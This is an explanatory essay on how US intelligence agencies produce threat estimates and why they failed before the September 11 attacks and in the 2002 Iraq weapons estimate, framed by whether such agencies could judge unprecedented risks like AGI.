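# Intelligence failures and how far security agencies can be trusted to judge unprecedented threats, including AGI

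## How a government agency arrives at a judgement about a threat

A government's intelligence agencies gather information about foreign powers and other dangers, often in secret, and interpret it for policymakers. An intelligence failure is a serious misjudgement or missed warning by these agencies. American agencies did not uncover the plot behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a year later they wrongly reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Several of the best-known failures involved events with no close precedent, such as a new kind of attack or the sudden end of a superpower.

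The same agencies may have to judge artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. AGI risk is the chance of large-scale harm from such systems through misuse, loss of human control or a destabilising race between states. Governments may assess that risk, regulate the companies that create it, or run their own AGI projects. In each role they would rely on official judgements about something nobody has seen before, so their record of judging unprecedented threats matters.

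Most of the evidence is American, because the United States has published more of its record than other countries have, though still only a fraction of it. Analysts wrote 1,500 formal estimates between 1950 and 1973, by one former officer's count reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*. The government has kept most later estimates classified.

### From a question to an estimate

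The US intelligence community consists of eighteen agencies, nine of them in the Defense Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) heads the community and is the president's principal adviser on intelligence. Congress created the post in 2004 on the advice of the 9/11 Commission. Until then, one official led both the intelligence community and the CIA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024).

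A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the U.S. intelligence community's most authoritative written judgement on a question. The National Intelligence Council, a small body of senior analysts under the DNI, produces NIEs and can start one itself. Committee chairs in Congress may also ask for one, as may senior civilian and military officials. For example, *H.R. 5167* (2025), a U.S. House of Representatives bill on the intelligence agencies, includes a request for an NIE on China's advances in biotechnology.

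If the biotechnology question goes forward, an officer of the Council first writes a paper called the terms of reference, which sets the key questions, the schedule and who will draft what, and circulates it to the agencies for comment. The choice of questions matters because if they cover only what Chinese laboratories can do today, nobody has to work out what those laboratories might do in ten years.

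Several agencies collect the information used to judge a threat. The CIA runs human sources, the National Security Agency intercepts communications, and the National Reconnaissance Office operates satellites. Satellites are less useful for studying laboratories than missile bases, so a judgement about laboratories would depend more on human sources and published science.

Analysts, often from several agencies, then write a draft. The Council criticises it and sends it to the agencies, whose representatives meet to work through the text line by line. They assign a confidence level to each key judgement, as the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* explains. The CIA's clandestine service checks the human sources. Finally, the heads of the agencies approve the text in a meeting chaired by the DNI, and the estimate goes to whoever asked for it, the president, other senior officials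 and members of Congress.

Seeking agreement on every line may lead drafters to settle on wording vague enough for everyone, or to stop raising objections without realising it. An agency that still disagrees can record its dissent. The State Department's analysts did so in a footnote to the 2002 Iraq estimate, while a 2007 estimate on Iran put disagreements in the main text, where a busy reader was more likely to see them. The time available also matters. The agencies finished the Iraq estimate in under three weeks because Congress was about to vote on war, whereas the Iran estimate took seventeen months.

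Presidents need most intelligence quickly, so news of a breakthrough at one Chinese laboratory would more likely go into the President's Daily Brief, a short set of classified articles. Lyndon Johnson was the first president to receive it, in 1964, according to The Cipher Brief's *Donald Trump and the President's Daily Brief*. In *Case Study*, its account of the Iraq estimate, the Robb-Silberman commission (2005), a presidential inquiry into American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, found that the articles' length left little room for caveats and that their headlines left none. It also found that a run of articles on one subject gives the impression of mounting confirmation even when they all rely on a single source.

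Leaders then decide what to do with the judgement. The intelligence scholar Stephen Marrin argues that they often ignore analysis because they have already made their own assessment and see the agencies' version as a duplicate (discussed in Trujillo, 2012, *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?*). Outsiders may never learn whether a leader read the warning. Before the United States attacked Iran in 2026, the National Intelligence Council judged that even a large assault would be unlikely to bring down the regime. The administration would not say whether the president had seen that assessment, according to Griffin's *Estimating the estimators*.

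This is the formal process, and in 2026 practice has fallen short of it. Banco and Landay (2026) report in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the Council in 2025 and has resumed work on only some of them. Griffin cites an account that several of the Council's senior staff also left in June 2026.

### Secrets, mysteries and degrees of certainty

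Some questions have an answer that somebody is hiding, such as how many missiles the Soviet Union owned, which a good enough spy could have found out. Other questions have no answer yet. Even Chinese scientists do not know whether they will achieve a particular breakthrough by 2035. *Review of Sensemaking* (Sheen, 2022) quotes a passage from the book it reviews that makes the same distinction, between "puzzles" and mysteries. Analysts can look for the answer to a puzzle, but the most they can offer for a mystery is a best estimate, perhaps with scenarios that test how far it depends on one factor or another.

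Since analysts seldom know for certain, they attach two labels to a major judgement, and the two are easy to confuse. One is likelihood, meaning how probable the event is. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that binds the whole community, gives analysts a fixed vocabulary for it:

| Permitted terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
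| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely, probable | 55–80% |
| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The other label is the confidence level (low, moderate or high), which rates the basis for the judgement by the number and reliability of the sources and by how well analysts understand the subject. An analyst could give both a coin toss and a power struggle in a closed country a roughly even chance of going either way. Confidence would be high for the coin but low for the power struggle if the analyst had only one second-hand source. A single well-placed informant might then move the estimate for the power struggle to 10 or 90 per cent. To avoid confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. However,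 the directive does not define the three levels, and agencies have applied them inconsistently.

Analysts' official vocabulary has no terms for probabilities below 1 per cent. This does little harm when the question is who will win a foreign election, but for a catastrophe that could kill millions, leaders would want to know whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

### What counts as a failure

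Ford writes in *Estimative Intelligence* that some estimates have been wrong, some too vague to use, and some accurate but ignored. When leaders receive a sound warning and do not act on it, the failure is one of policy. For example, according to The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, the warnings of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine were early and correct, but allied governments strengthened their defences only after the war had begun. The 2002 Iraq estimate, by contrast, was an intelligence failure because the agencies got the facts wrong.

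An analyst can make a sound judgement and still be wrong. If an analyst gives ten events a 30 per cent chance each, about three of them should happen even if the estimates are good. In *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review of a book by the political scientist Richard Betts, Dujmovic (2007) writes that analysts can be wrong for the right reasons. The commission on Iraq applied much the same test. It blamed analysts for handling the evidence poorly and for not telling leaders how little of it they had, but not for suspecting that Saddam Hussein still had weapons.

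Errors include both missed threats, such as Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, and false alarms, such as the Iraq estimate. People often disagree about who is responsible for a missed threat. The CIA journal article *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* treats the Hamas attack as an apparent failure by Israeli intelligence, while The Cipher Brief counts it among the cases in which the signals were there but institutions did not respond.

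### Betts's argument that some failures are inevitable

Each intelligence failure brings calls to reorganise the agencies so that it cannot happen again. Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that no reorganisation could achieve this, and his argument still shapes the debate.

An agency's judgement about a threat begins with the evidence, which is nearly always ambiguous. Analysts have too little of it, or too much, and parts of it conflict. If they play down the conflicts, leaders become more certain than they should be. If they report every doubt, they commit to no judgement, and leaders can pick whichever passage supports a policy they already favour.

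Leaders, meanwhile, have very little time. Betts recalled that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff he never read all the analysis relevant to his own work. People in a hurry fall back on what they already believe. Betts therefore held that the leaders who receive intelligence make the most serious mistakes more often than the analysts who write it or the collectors who gather it.

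Correcting one kind of error tends to produce another. After a surprise attack, agencies naturally warn more readily, which produces more false alarms and makes the people they warn less likely to listen. In May 1973 Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, thought an Arab attack was more likely than his intelligence officers did, but none came. This left him without the standing to argue with them in October, when the attack did come. Assuming the worst about every threat has a similar effect, because it becomes hard to tell which threats are most urgent. Appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view can also backfire, as Trujillo explains in summarising Betts, because colleagues learn to discount objections they know are compulsory. Reforms also take time and money, and they decay once the memory of the disaster fades.

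It is also hard to tell from the record whether a remedy is working. Betts repeats the story of a British Foreign Office researcher who denied every year from 1903 to 1950 that war was coming, and who reputedly said, "I was only wrong twice." He was right in about 95 per cent of years but failed to predict either world war. Conversely, a successful warning can look like a mistake, because the enemy may call off the attack once surprise is lost.

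Betts's claim that intelligence failures are inevitable means only that the error rate cannot reach zero. He allowed that reform at the margins can make errors less frequent, and he did not estimate the rate that would remain, so his argument does not excuse any particular failure. The Iraq case also fits poorly with his emphasis on leaders, because the commission found faults at every stage of the agencies' own work and attributed them to poor practice that people could have corrected, not to bad luck.

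### What makes a risk novel

Betts drew mostly on surprise attacks and wars, which are rare but familiar. A novel strategic risk is a threat of national or global scale with no close precedent. Analysts assessing one lack several things they normally rely on.

An analyst judging the chance of a coup can start from the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. An unprecedented threat has no base rate, so a phrase such as "very unlikely" expresses the analyst's opinion, even though it looks like a measurement.

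Analysts also lack agreed indicators for an unprecedented threat, meaning signs they decide in advance to watch for. Under the directive on analytic standards, analysts should identify indicators that would change their judgement. The indicators of a coming invasion are well understood, such as troops gathering and field hospitals appearing near a border. With an unprecedented threat, specialists may disagree about what the early signs would be, or whether there would be any.

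Agencies also divide their work largely by country and type of weapon, so a danger that fits no existing division often has no office responsible for it and may get only the spare attention of several. National estimates cover foreign developments and do not directly compare American with foreign capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*. A danger arising inside an American company, such as one from AGI, would therefore fall largely outside their scope. AI as a whole has its own heading in ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), but that report mainly covers the year ahead.

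AGI raises both kinds of question that analysts face, secrets and mysteries. Spies might discover how capable a rival's unreleased model is, so that would be a secret. Whether people could keep control of systems more capable than themselves is a mystery, which spying can't resolve. For threats of this sort, Proctor (2024), in a study of strategic warning, recommends focusing more on possibilities than on probabilities, and argues that whoever gives a warning should try to persuade leaders to decide. That advice is in tension with the directive, under which analysts must not shape an assessment to advocate a policy. An analyst who came to think AGI dangerous would have to argue the point strongly enough for busy people to act on it, despite thin evidence and no past cases, and without appearing to campaign.

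## Noticing a threat without precedent: the September 11 attacks

On 11 September 2001 nineteen members of al Qaeda, the Islamist terrorist organisation that Osama bin Laden led from Afghanistan, hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and a third into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. The attacks killed 2,977 people, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026). Before then, al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. Earlier surprise attacks on the United States, such as Pearl Harbor, had come from major powers, whereas nineteen hijackers carried out this one. Anyone who judged the danger by terrorists' past attacks would have greatly underestimated it.

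The 9/11 Commission, an independent inquiry with ten members, investigated what had gone wrong. In *Foresight-and Hindsight*, the chapter of its 2004 report that sets out its main findings, the commission blamed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management.

The 9/11 Commission faulted leaders' policy choices as well as the government's capabilities and management. Officials in two administrations regarded an invasion of Afghanistan as practically inconceivable, and neither president retaliated for al Qaeda's bombing of the destroyer USS Cole in October 2000. The government's capabilities fell short because it fought al Qaeda with the institutions it had used at the end of the Cold War. Its air defences, for example, watched for planes coming from overseas. Management failed because nobody put together the information that different agencies held. In January 2000 the CIA learned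 that Khalid al Mihdhar, a future hijacker, had an American visa, but it neither told the FBI nor put him on a watchlist. He landed in Los Angeles that month unnoticed. The commission listed ten missed opportunities of this sort between January 2000 and August 2001.

The failure of imagination bears most directly on how agencies notice a new threat, and the commission thought it also explained part of the policy failure. Its members believed that Presidents Clinton and Bush were both worried about al Qaeda, but that stronger action in Afghanistan must have seemed out of proportion to the danger. Several officials had thought of such an attack, despite what the phrase "failure of imagination" suggests. The evidence shows mainly that nobody worked out what followed from the idea.

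### What analysts wrote about al Qaeda

In July 1995 the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on foreign terrorism in the United States. They predicted attacks there, expected the danger to grow over several years, and named the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the likely targets. They thought the greatest danger came from loose, temporary groups that could draw on a worldwide network of training camps and safe havens. The agencies also recognised that the men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 had wanted to kill many people rather than achieve a traditional political goal. The 9/11 Commission called the estimate an excellent summary of what was then known.

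Over the next two years the agencies learned that bin Laden headed his own group, which had its own commanders, chose its own targets and had been involved in attacks on American troops in Yemen and Somalia. In 1995 the danger had seemed to lack this kind of organisation. Yet the analysts who updated the estimate in 1997 discussed none of these findings. Their six pages mention bin Laden in three sentences, one of which calls him a "terrorist financier", and do not mention al Qaeda. The agencies completed no further national estimate on terrorism before the attacks.

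Analysts kept writing about al Qaeda, including good papers on bin Laden's political philosophy and his command of the network. According to *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, the President's Daily Brief carried more than 40 articles relating to bin Laden between 20 January and 10 September 2001. John McLaughlin, then deputy director of central intelligence, told the commission that the combined output of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center far exceeded anything a new estimate could have offered. But he conceded that the Center's 30 to 40 analysts worked mostly on intelligence collection. Nobody produced a complete account of al Qaeda's strategy or the scale of the threat.

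A new estimate would also have brought a disagreement into the open. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, asked "Is al Qida a big deal?" in a note to the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, on 4 September 2001. Some officials, he wrote, implicitly treated al Qaeda as a nuisance that killed about twenty Americans every 18 to 24 months, in which case existing policy might be about right. Others saw it as the leading edge of a much larger movement. The first view was a base-rate argument, and it described the past fairly accurately. Because the agencies put dissents in writing, an estimate might have shown the president and Congress that this argument depended on the future resembling the past. Even Clarke, who was more worried than most, asked Rice to imagine the aftermath of an attack that had killed hundreds, not thousands.

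In late 2000 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, recognised that the government lacked strategic analysis of al Qaeda, meaning analysis of the whole threat rather than the latest report. The Counterterrorist Center opened a branch for this work in July 2001 and won approval to add about ten analysts, but struggled to find them. The branch's head started work on 10 September, the day before the attacks.

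### Four steps the agencies skipped

After Pearl Harbor, American agencies spent decades developing methods to avoid another surprise attack, mainly by the Soviet Union. The 9/11 Commission found that nearly all these methods had four elements. Analysts think about how an enemy might attack, then choose indicators of the most dangerous possibilities. Agencies collect intelligence on those indicators where they can. The government then adopts defences that would stop the most dangerous attacks or at least give earlier warning. Each step depends on the one before, since analysts cannot choose indicators of an attack they have not thought through.

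The Counterterrorist Center, which had taken over responsibility for warning of terrorist attacks, did not analyse how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. It also did not examine the problem from al Qaeda's side, known as red-team analysis, although suicide attacks had become a main tactic of Middle Eastern terrorists. The 9/11 Commission believed that such an analysis would soon have identified the hardest part of the plan, which was finding people who were willing to die and could fly a large jet. Terrorists had never had such people before.

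Given that constraint, one indicator would have been suspected extremists learning to fly large jets or trying to buy advanced flight simulators. The Center drew up no indicators for this kind of attack, so nobody asked the collecting agencies to look for any.

Two relevant reports reached the agencies in the summer of 2001. In July an FBI report from Arizona described possible terrorist interest in aircraft training. In August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, whose behaviour at a Minnesota flight school had aroused suspicion. Tenet and other senior CIA officials were briefed on the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but the briefing did not change the warnings the agencies issued. The FBI's acting director did not hear of the arrest until 11 September.

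No agency examined how well the country could protect aircraft from hijackers or protect itself from a hijacked aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated airline security, responded to specific and credible threats but did not look for general weaknesses. A serious study could have led it to harden cockpit doors, put air marshals on domestic flights, or warn crews that hijackers might not behave as their training described.

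The commission concluded that the methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". It found one important exception in al Qaeda's efforts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where analysts did regularly apply the methods. So the methods could work on a terrorist group, and the agencies had the people to use them, at least for one kind of attack.

The choice of that one subject also suggests what officials thought a catastrophe would look like. Paul Pillar, the Center's head of analysis until 1999, took warnings of catastrophic terrorism to be about unconventional weapons and doubted even those. In a 2001 book he wrote that it would be a mistake to redefine counterterrorism around "catastrophic" or "super" terrorism, because such labels did not describe most of the attacks the country would face or most of the harm they would do. He was right about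 most attacks, but the typical attack was a poor guide to the total harm, because September 11 killed some sixty times as many people as all of al Qaeda's earlier attacks on Americans.

### Why a hijacking meant hostages

The 9/11 Commission called the possibility of a suicide hijacking "imaginable, and imagined". In 1994 Algerian hijackers seized an airliner, probably to blow it up over Paris and possibly to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. A terrorist arrested by the Philippine police in 1995 said that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In 1998 the agencies received two reports that they could not corroborate, one of a plan to fly an aircraft full of explosives into an American city and the other of a group of Libyans who hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center.

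Several officials had thought about the consequences of terrorists using an aircraft as a weapon. In 1998 Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters from a nearby base but would need the president to tell them when they could shoot, and had no mechanism for asking him. The exercise ended without a solution. In 2000 a Justice Department lawyer, apparently on his own initiative, wrote 34 pages on the law of shooting down a civilian aircraft. In its notes, the 9/11 Commission quotes his view that a fuelled Boeing 747 could destroy "virtually any building located anywhere in the world".

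The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) came closest to envisaging the real event. During planning for a 2001 exercise, someone proposed simulating a hijacked airliner from overseas crashing into the Pentagon. The planners rejected the idea as too unrealistic and too distracting from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea. NORAD did practise against aircraft used as weapons, but it assumed they would come from abroad, leaving time to intercept them.

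Many people had the idea, but it had little influence, partly because officials expected hijackers to take hostages and bargain for something. Hijackers had usually done so, and the reports about al Qaeda seemed to fit. On 4 December 1998 the President's Daily Brief to Clinton described a hijacking that bin Laden was reportedly planning in order to free Omar Abdel Rahman, known as the Blind Sheikh, and other prisoners. Rahman was in an American prison for his part in a 1993 plot to bomb sites in New York.

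In August 1999, the FAA's intelligence analysts summarized what was known about the hijacking threat. One of their scenarios was a "suicide hijacking operation", which they judged unlikely because it "does not offer an opportunity for dialogue" that could free Rahman. They therefore called it "an option of last resort".

The FAA's reasoning is valid if the hijackers want prisoners released, because they can't bargain with dead hostages. But the analysts had little reason to assume that was the only aim. The agencies could not corroborate the 1998 report of a plot to free Rahman. The 1995 estimate had found that the men who bombed the World Trade Center wanted mass casualties, and al Qaeda had already carried out suicide attacks with truck bombs. These facts would have made a suicide hijacking look like a natural next step if analysts had applied them to aircraft. The CIA could have tested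 the FAA's assumption, but it wrote no assessment of possible hijackings.

This view of hijackings shaped how officials read later reports. In May 2001, after reports of a possible hostage plot, the FAA warned airlines of "an airline hijacking to free terrorists incarcerated in the United States". An FAA official had earlier dismissed the Libyan plot partly because Libya's aircraft lacked the range to reach New York, which assumed the attackers would use their own plane.

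The FAA did consider suicide hijackings. Aviation Week's *Ex- 9/11 Commissioners Rate Today's Security* reports that the agency's intelligence unit warned in 1998 and 1999 that al Qaeda might crash a hijacked jet into an American landmark. UPI's *New Sept. 11 report shows U.S. blunders* (2005) recounts that in spring 2001 the FAA told airports that a domestic hijacking would probably suit a hijacker who wanted "to commit suicide in a spectacular explosion". But in a presentation to airlines and airports before the attacks, it added that "fortunately, we have no indication" of any group thinking along those lines. The lack of an indication meant very little, since nobody had chosen indicators or asked anyone to look for them. The FAA gave airlines 27 special security briefings between May and 11 September. Two covered hijackings overseas, and none covered suicide hijackings.

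### Hindsight and the flood of warnings

Critics can fairly object that the relevant clues stand out only because we know what happened. The 9/11 Commission raised this problem itself, quoting the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's remark about Pearl Harbor that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". The Commission chose to study aircraft as weapons because terrorists had used them that way. Someone who searched the files for warnings of an attack by boat or crop-duster would probably find some too, along with officials who had set them aside.

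The best reply is that the commission's main criticism does not require anyone to have predicted the attack. We can ask whether analysts worked through the main ways a known enemy might strike, even if they could not have known which one it would choose. The agencies believed this work was worthwhile, since they had done it for decades on the Soviet Union and were doing it on al Qaeda's unconventional weapons. The FAA paper dates from two years before the attacks, so people could have noticed its weak premise without hindsight.

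Hindsight weakens the claim that the four steps would have worked. A red team would plausibly have identified the shortage of suicidal pilots, because the shortage follows from the plan and not from anything learned later. But flight schools trained many foreign students, so the indicator would have produced false alarms, and the commission could not estimate how many. It also could not know whether the FBI would have found the other pilots in the few weeks between Moussaoui's arrest and the attacks.

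The number of warnings is a more practical objection. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, probably hundreds of thousands, of threat reports. The FAA alone had at least 52 warnings about al Qaeda between April 2001 and the attacks, none specific enough to call for particular precautions, according to JURIST's *Declassified report on aviation security* (2005). FAA spokeswoman Laura Brown said the agency had no information about "means or methods" that would have let it tailor its defences.

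This defence is partly circular. Intelligence reports rarely describe an enemy's method, which is why analysts are supposed to work out the likely methods in advance. Indicators also help people pick out the relevant reports from a flood of them. An official who had "suspected extremists training on large jets" on a list of indicators would have had a reason to connect the Arizona report with the Minnesota arrest.

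American agencies abroad also acted on warnings that gave few details. In June 2001 the military raised its alert to the highest level in six countries, the Fifth Fleet left port in Bahrain, and the embassy in Yemen closed after a threat against it. Domestic agencies did far less, partly because warnings about attacks at home were vaguer, but they also lacked a plan. Clarke's deputy, Roger Cressey, told the commission that agencies overseas had a "playbook" for such threats, while domestic agencies had none and nobody told them to write one.

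The objection still has some force, because each imagined attack needs its own indicators and defences, and the government can't pay for all of them. In testimony to Congress, published by Brookings as *The 9/11 Commission Report*, one scholar warned that imagination was not enough and that good intelligence work also depended on judgement and allocating resources sensibly. The commission offered no rule for choosing which imagined attacks to spend money guarding against.

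### Whether the reforms matched the diagnosis

Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence and gave a legal basis to a National Counterterrorism Center, which pools information from the various agencies. Neither reform clearly follows from the diagnosis of a failure of imagination. If analysts failed because they did not work through an unfamiliar kind of attack, it is hard to see how a new official above the agencies would make them do so. The CIA's *Evolution of Intel Reform* gives this doubt some support, since it describes the basic questions behind reform as how much central managerial authority was needed and where in the government to put it.

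According to the Hoover Institution, the federal judge Richard Posner argued in a book that the 9/11 Commission had exaggerated the benefits of central control and neglected existing scholarship on surprise attacks. In *Unintelligent Design*, published in The National Interest, Pillar wrote that the commission's leaders put good relations with victims' families and unity between the parties ahead of the report's accuracy. The commission had criticised his work, so he has a stake in the matter, but his point that the CIA was already a central agency, independent of any department, does not depend on his motives.

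The best defense of the reforms is that they addressed the management failure, for which the commission had strong evidence. In December 1998 Tenet wrote to senior officials, "We are at war", and asked them to spare no resources against bin Laden. The head of the National Security Agency thought the memo applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies. A director with real authority over all the agencies might have cleared up the confusion. Thomas Kean, the commission's chairman, later said that most members felt the attack would have been prevented if the agencies had been talking to each other.

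The 9/11 Commission Report was more cautious than Kean and considered it unlikely that watchlisting Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi would, by itself, have stopped the plot. Neither man was a pilot, and al Qaeda coped when other operatives failed to enter the country. Sharing information would have given the FBI a better chance, but somebody would still have had to see what the information meant. In December 2009, five years after the reforms, a Nigerian passenger tried to set off a device on an airliner approaching Detroit. Analysts at the CIA and the new counterterrorism centre already had access to information about him but had not connected it.

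The commission did urge the government to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing" imagination, through regular red-team analysis and lists of indicators, and the House Intelligence Committee repeated the call in 2026. But Congress can create an office more easily than it can change how people think. The mismatch between the diagnosis and the reforms is therefore stronger evidence against the reforms than against the diagnosis.

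In her exchange with Rovner and Long, *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (2006), the political scientist Amy Zegart attributes the agencies' lack of preparation to an "adaptation failure" after the Cold War. Her diagnosis differs from the commission's but is compatible with it, because an organisation that was slow to adapt might well keep its best warning methods for the Soviet Union and not use them against terrorists.

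### Whether leaders had already been warned

On 6 August 2001 the President's Daily Brief included an article headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". The Bush administration declassified it in 2004, as War on the Rocks' *'Bin Ladin Determined To Strike'* (2021) notes. It has become the main evidence cited for the view that leaders, not analysts, were at fault. Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar, took that view before the House Intelligence Committee in May 2026. *Testimony From Bruce Hoffman on Reviewing the 9/11 Commission & Intelligence Reform* summarises his evidence and describes the article as the thirty-sixth such warning that year. Hoffman questioned whether September 11 was fundamentally an intelligence failure, and argued that even the best intelligence is useless if political leaders are unwilling or unable to act.

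According to the 9/11 Commission, the CIA's August article was the thirty-sixth item that year relating to bin Laden or al Qaeda, and the first devoted to a possible attack inside the United States. The earlier briefings had mentioned general threats to America, but all the specific threats in them concerned places overseas. The CIA wrote the article because President Bush had asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States.

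Much of the evidence in the article was old, including bin Laden's television interviews of 1997 and 1998, the uncorroborated report about hijacking a plane to free Rahman, and a plot against Los Angeles airport in 1999. The more recent material consisted of suspicious activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings or other types of attacks", surveillance of federal buildings in New York, and a call to an American embassy in May about a group planning attacks with explosives. The article gave no date or target. It also said that the FBI was conducting about 70 full investigations related to bin Laden, but the CIA had repeated the FBI's figure without examining its basis.

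Two CIA analysts who worked on the article saw it as a chance to tell the president that the threat was current and serious. Bush told the commission that he read it as history and found the 70 investigations heartening. The commission found no sign that he and his top advisers discussed a possible attack in the United States again before 11 September, and the National Security Council held no meeting about it.

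Hoffman's case is stronger when it rests on the whole summer. In late June the agencies warned of a high probability of "spectacular" attacks with many casualties, and Clarke told Rice that analysts at four agencies agreed with him that a major attack was likely in July. Tenet later said that "the system was blinking red". Yet when the White House gathered officials from domestic agencies on 5 July, the officials understood that they could not send warnings to their field offices. Rice and her deputy did not think it was their job to coordinate the domestic agencies. The FBI told its offices to be ready to respond to an attack but did not ask them to find out whether anyone was planning one. Stephen Marrin, in *The Future of Intelligence* by Immerman, Betts and colleagues (2023), likewise places the problem more in policy, or in its link with intelligence, than in intelligence.

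The failure was partly one of policy. Leaders had a clear and correct warning that al Qaeda was about to attack Americans somewhere, but they did little to prepare at home, and the commission listed this as a policy failure. They had no comparable warning about where or how the attack would come, or that it could kill thousands, and the agencies had not done the analysis that might have produced one. Clarke, who had pressed hardest for action, acknowledged that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the new administration had adopted it at once.

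## Weighing evidence under a shared assumption: the 2002 Iraq estimate

Before September 11, analysts had not thought through an unfamiliar kind of attack. A year later, they badly overstated a danger they had studied for more than a decade, Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In October 2002 the intelligence community issued a National Intelligence Estimate titled *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which senators had requested before voting on whether to authorise war. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles of these weapons.

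The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the estimate with the intelligence behind it. *Case Study*, by the 2005 commission on Iraq, covers much of the same ground but also draws on the President's Daily Brief, which the White House had withheld from the senators. Both inquiries blamed poor analysis and found no evidence that political pressure had changed it, though some senators disputed the finding on political pressure.

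### What the agencies claimed and what investigators found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group looked for the weapons and interviewed the Iraqis who had worked on them. The table compares the agencies' main claims with what the group found.

| Subject | The agencies' judgement, October 2002 | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programme and, if left unchecked, would probably have a bomb within the decade (moderate confidence) | Iraq had not tried to rebuild the programme after 1991, and its ability to do so had decayed |
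| Biological | Iraq had biological weapons, mobile factories to make them and a larger programme than before the 1991 Gulf War (high confidence) | Iraq had destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992, and there was no evidence of mobile factories |
| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably held between 100 and 500 tonnes of agent | There were no substantial stockpiles and no credible signs of production after 1991 |
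| Drones | Iraq was developing small drones, probably to spread biological agents | The commission judged the claim wrong, and the Senate committee saw no pre-war report of such a plan |

The agencies were right that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed. On drones, the Air Force said in a footnote that other missions were more likely, and the Senate committee thought the footnote matched the evidence better than the main text.

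Earlier estimates had judged that Iraq *could* have biological weapons, but in 2002 the agencies wrote that it "has" them. They expressed high confidence in that claim, although it rested largely on information from one man to whom they had no direct access.

### How a suspicion became a presumption

Analysts had good reason to suspect Iraq. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, hidden weapons programmes and obstructed UN inspectors, and Iraq could not account for stocks it had once declared.

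Analysts also remembered making the opposite mistake. In November 1990 the agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been pursuing a wide range of uranium enrichment methods and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected. They had also underestimated its biological weapons, thinking before the war that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of agent. In the mid-1990s, after Saddam's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted to having made about 30,000.

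For some years this lesson made analysts watchful but not certain. Through the mid-1990s they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb once it started. In 1997 they wrote that they could not tell whether it had started. As late as December 2000 they judged that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps to rebuild its nuclear programme.

But their information was getting worse. The agencies had relied heavily on UN inspectors, who left in 1998, and after that had no human source inside Iraq reporting on its weapons. A review published by the CIA found that the pre-war analysis drew heavily on information from before late 1998. Analysts expected Saddam to take advantage of the inspectors' absence, so they looked for signs that he had. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described the result as "a hypothesis in search of evidence".

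In 2002 some analysts feared a repeat of the surprise of 1991. The Senate committee thought criticism of the agencies for missing the September 11 plot had probably strengthened their bias. Betts had described this tendency to overcorrect. Ellen Laipson, a former vice chair of the National Intelligence Council, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation* that analysts see warning as their core mission, so it seldom occurs to them that things might be better than they look.

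In the commission's account, the suspicion became a presumption, and analysts came to require evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons, which is very hard to supply for a country known to hide things. Managers told the officers who recruited spies to find out where the weapons were and how many Iraq had, but not whether it had any. Analysts valued information from sources who described weapons, but tended to assume that sources who denied the programmes existed were lying or did not know.

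Analysts treated Iraq's purchases the same way. Iraq often bought equipment through front companies, and analysts argued that it would not hide a legitimate purchase. But Iraq also used front companies for ordinary goods, partly because UN approval was slow and partly because secret deals made it easier for officials to take a cut. Analysts who monitored Iraq's trade under UN sanctions knew this.

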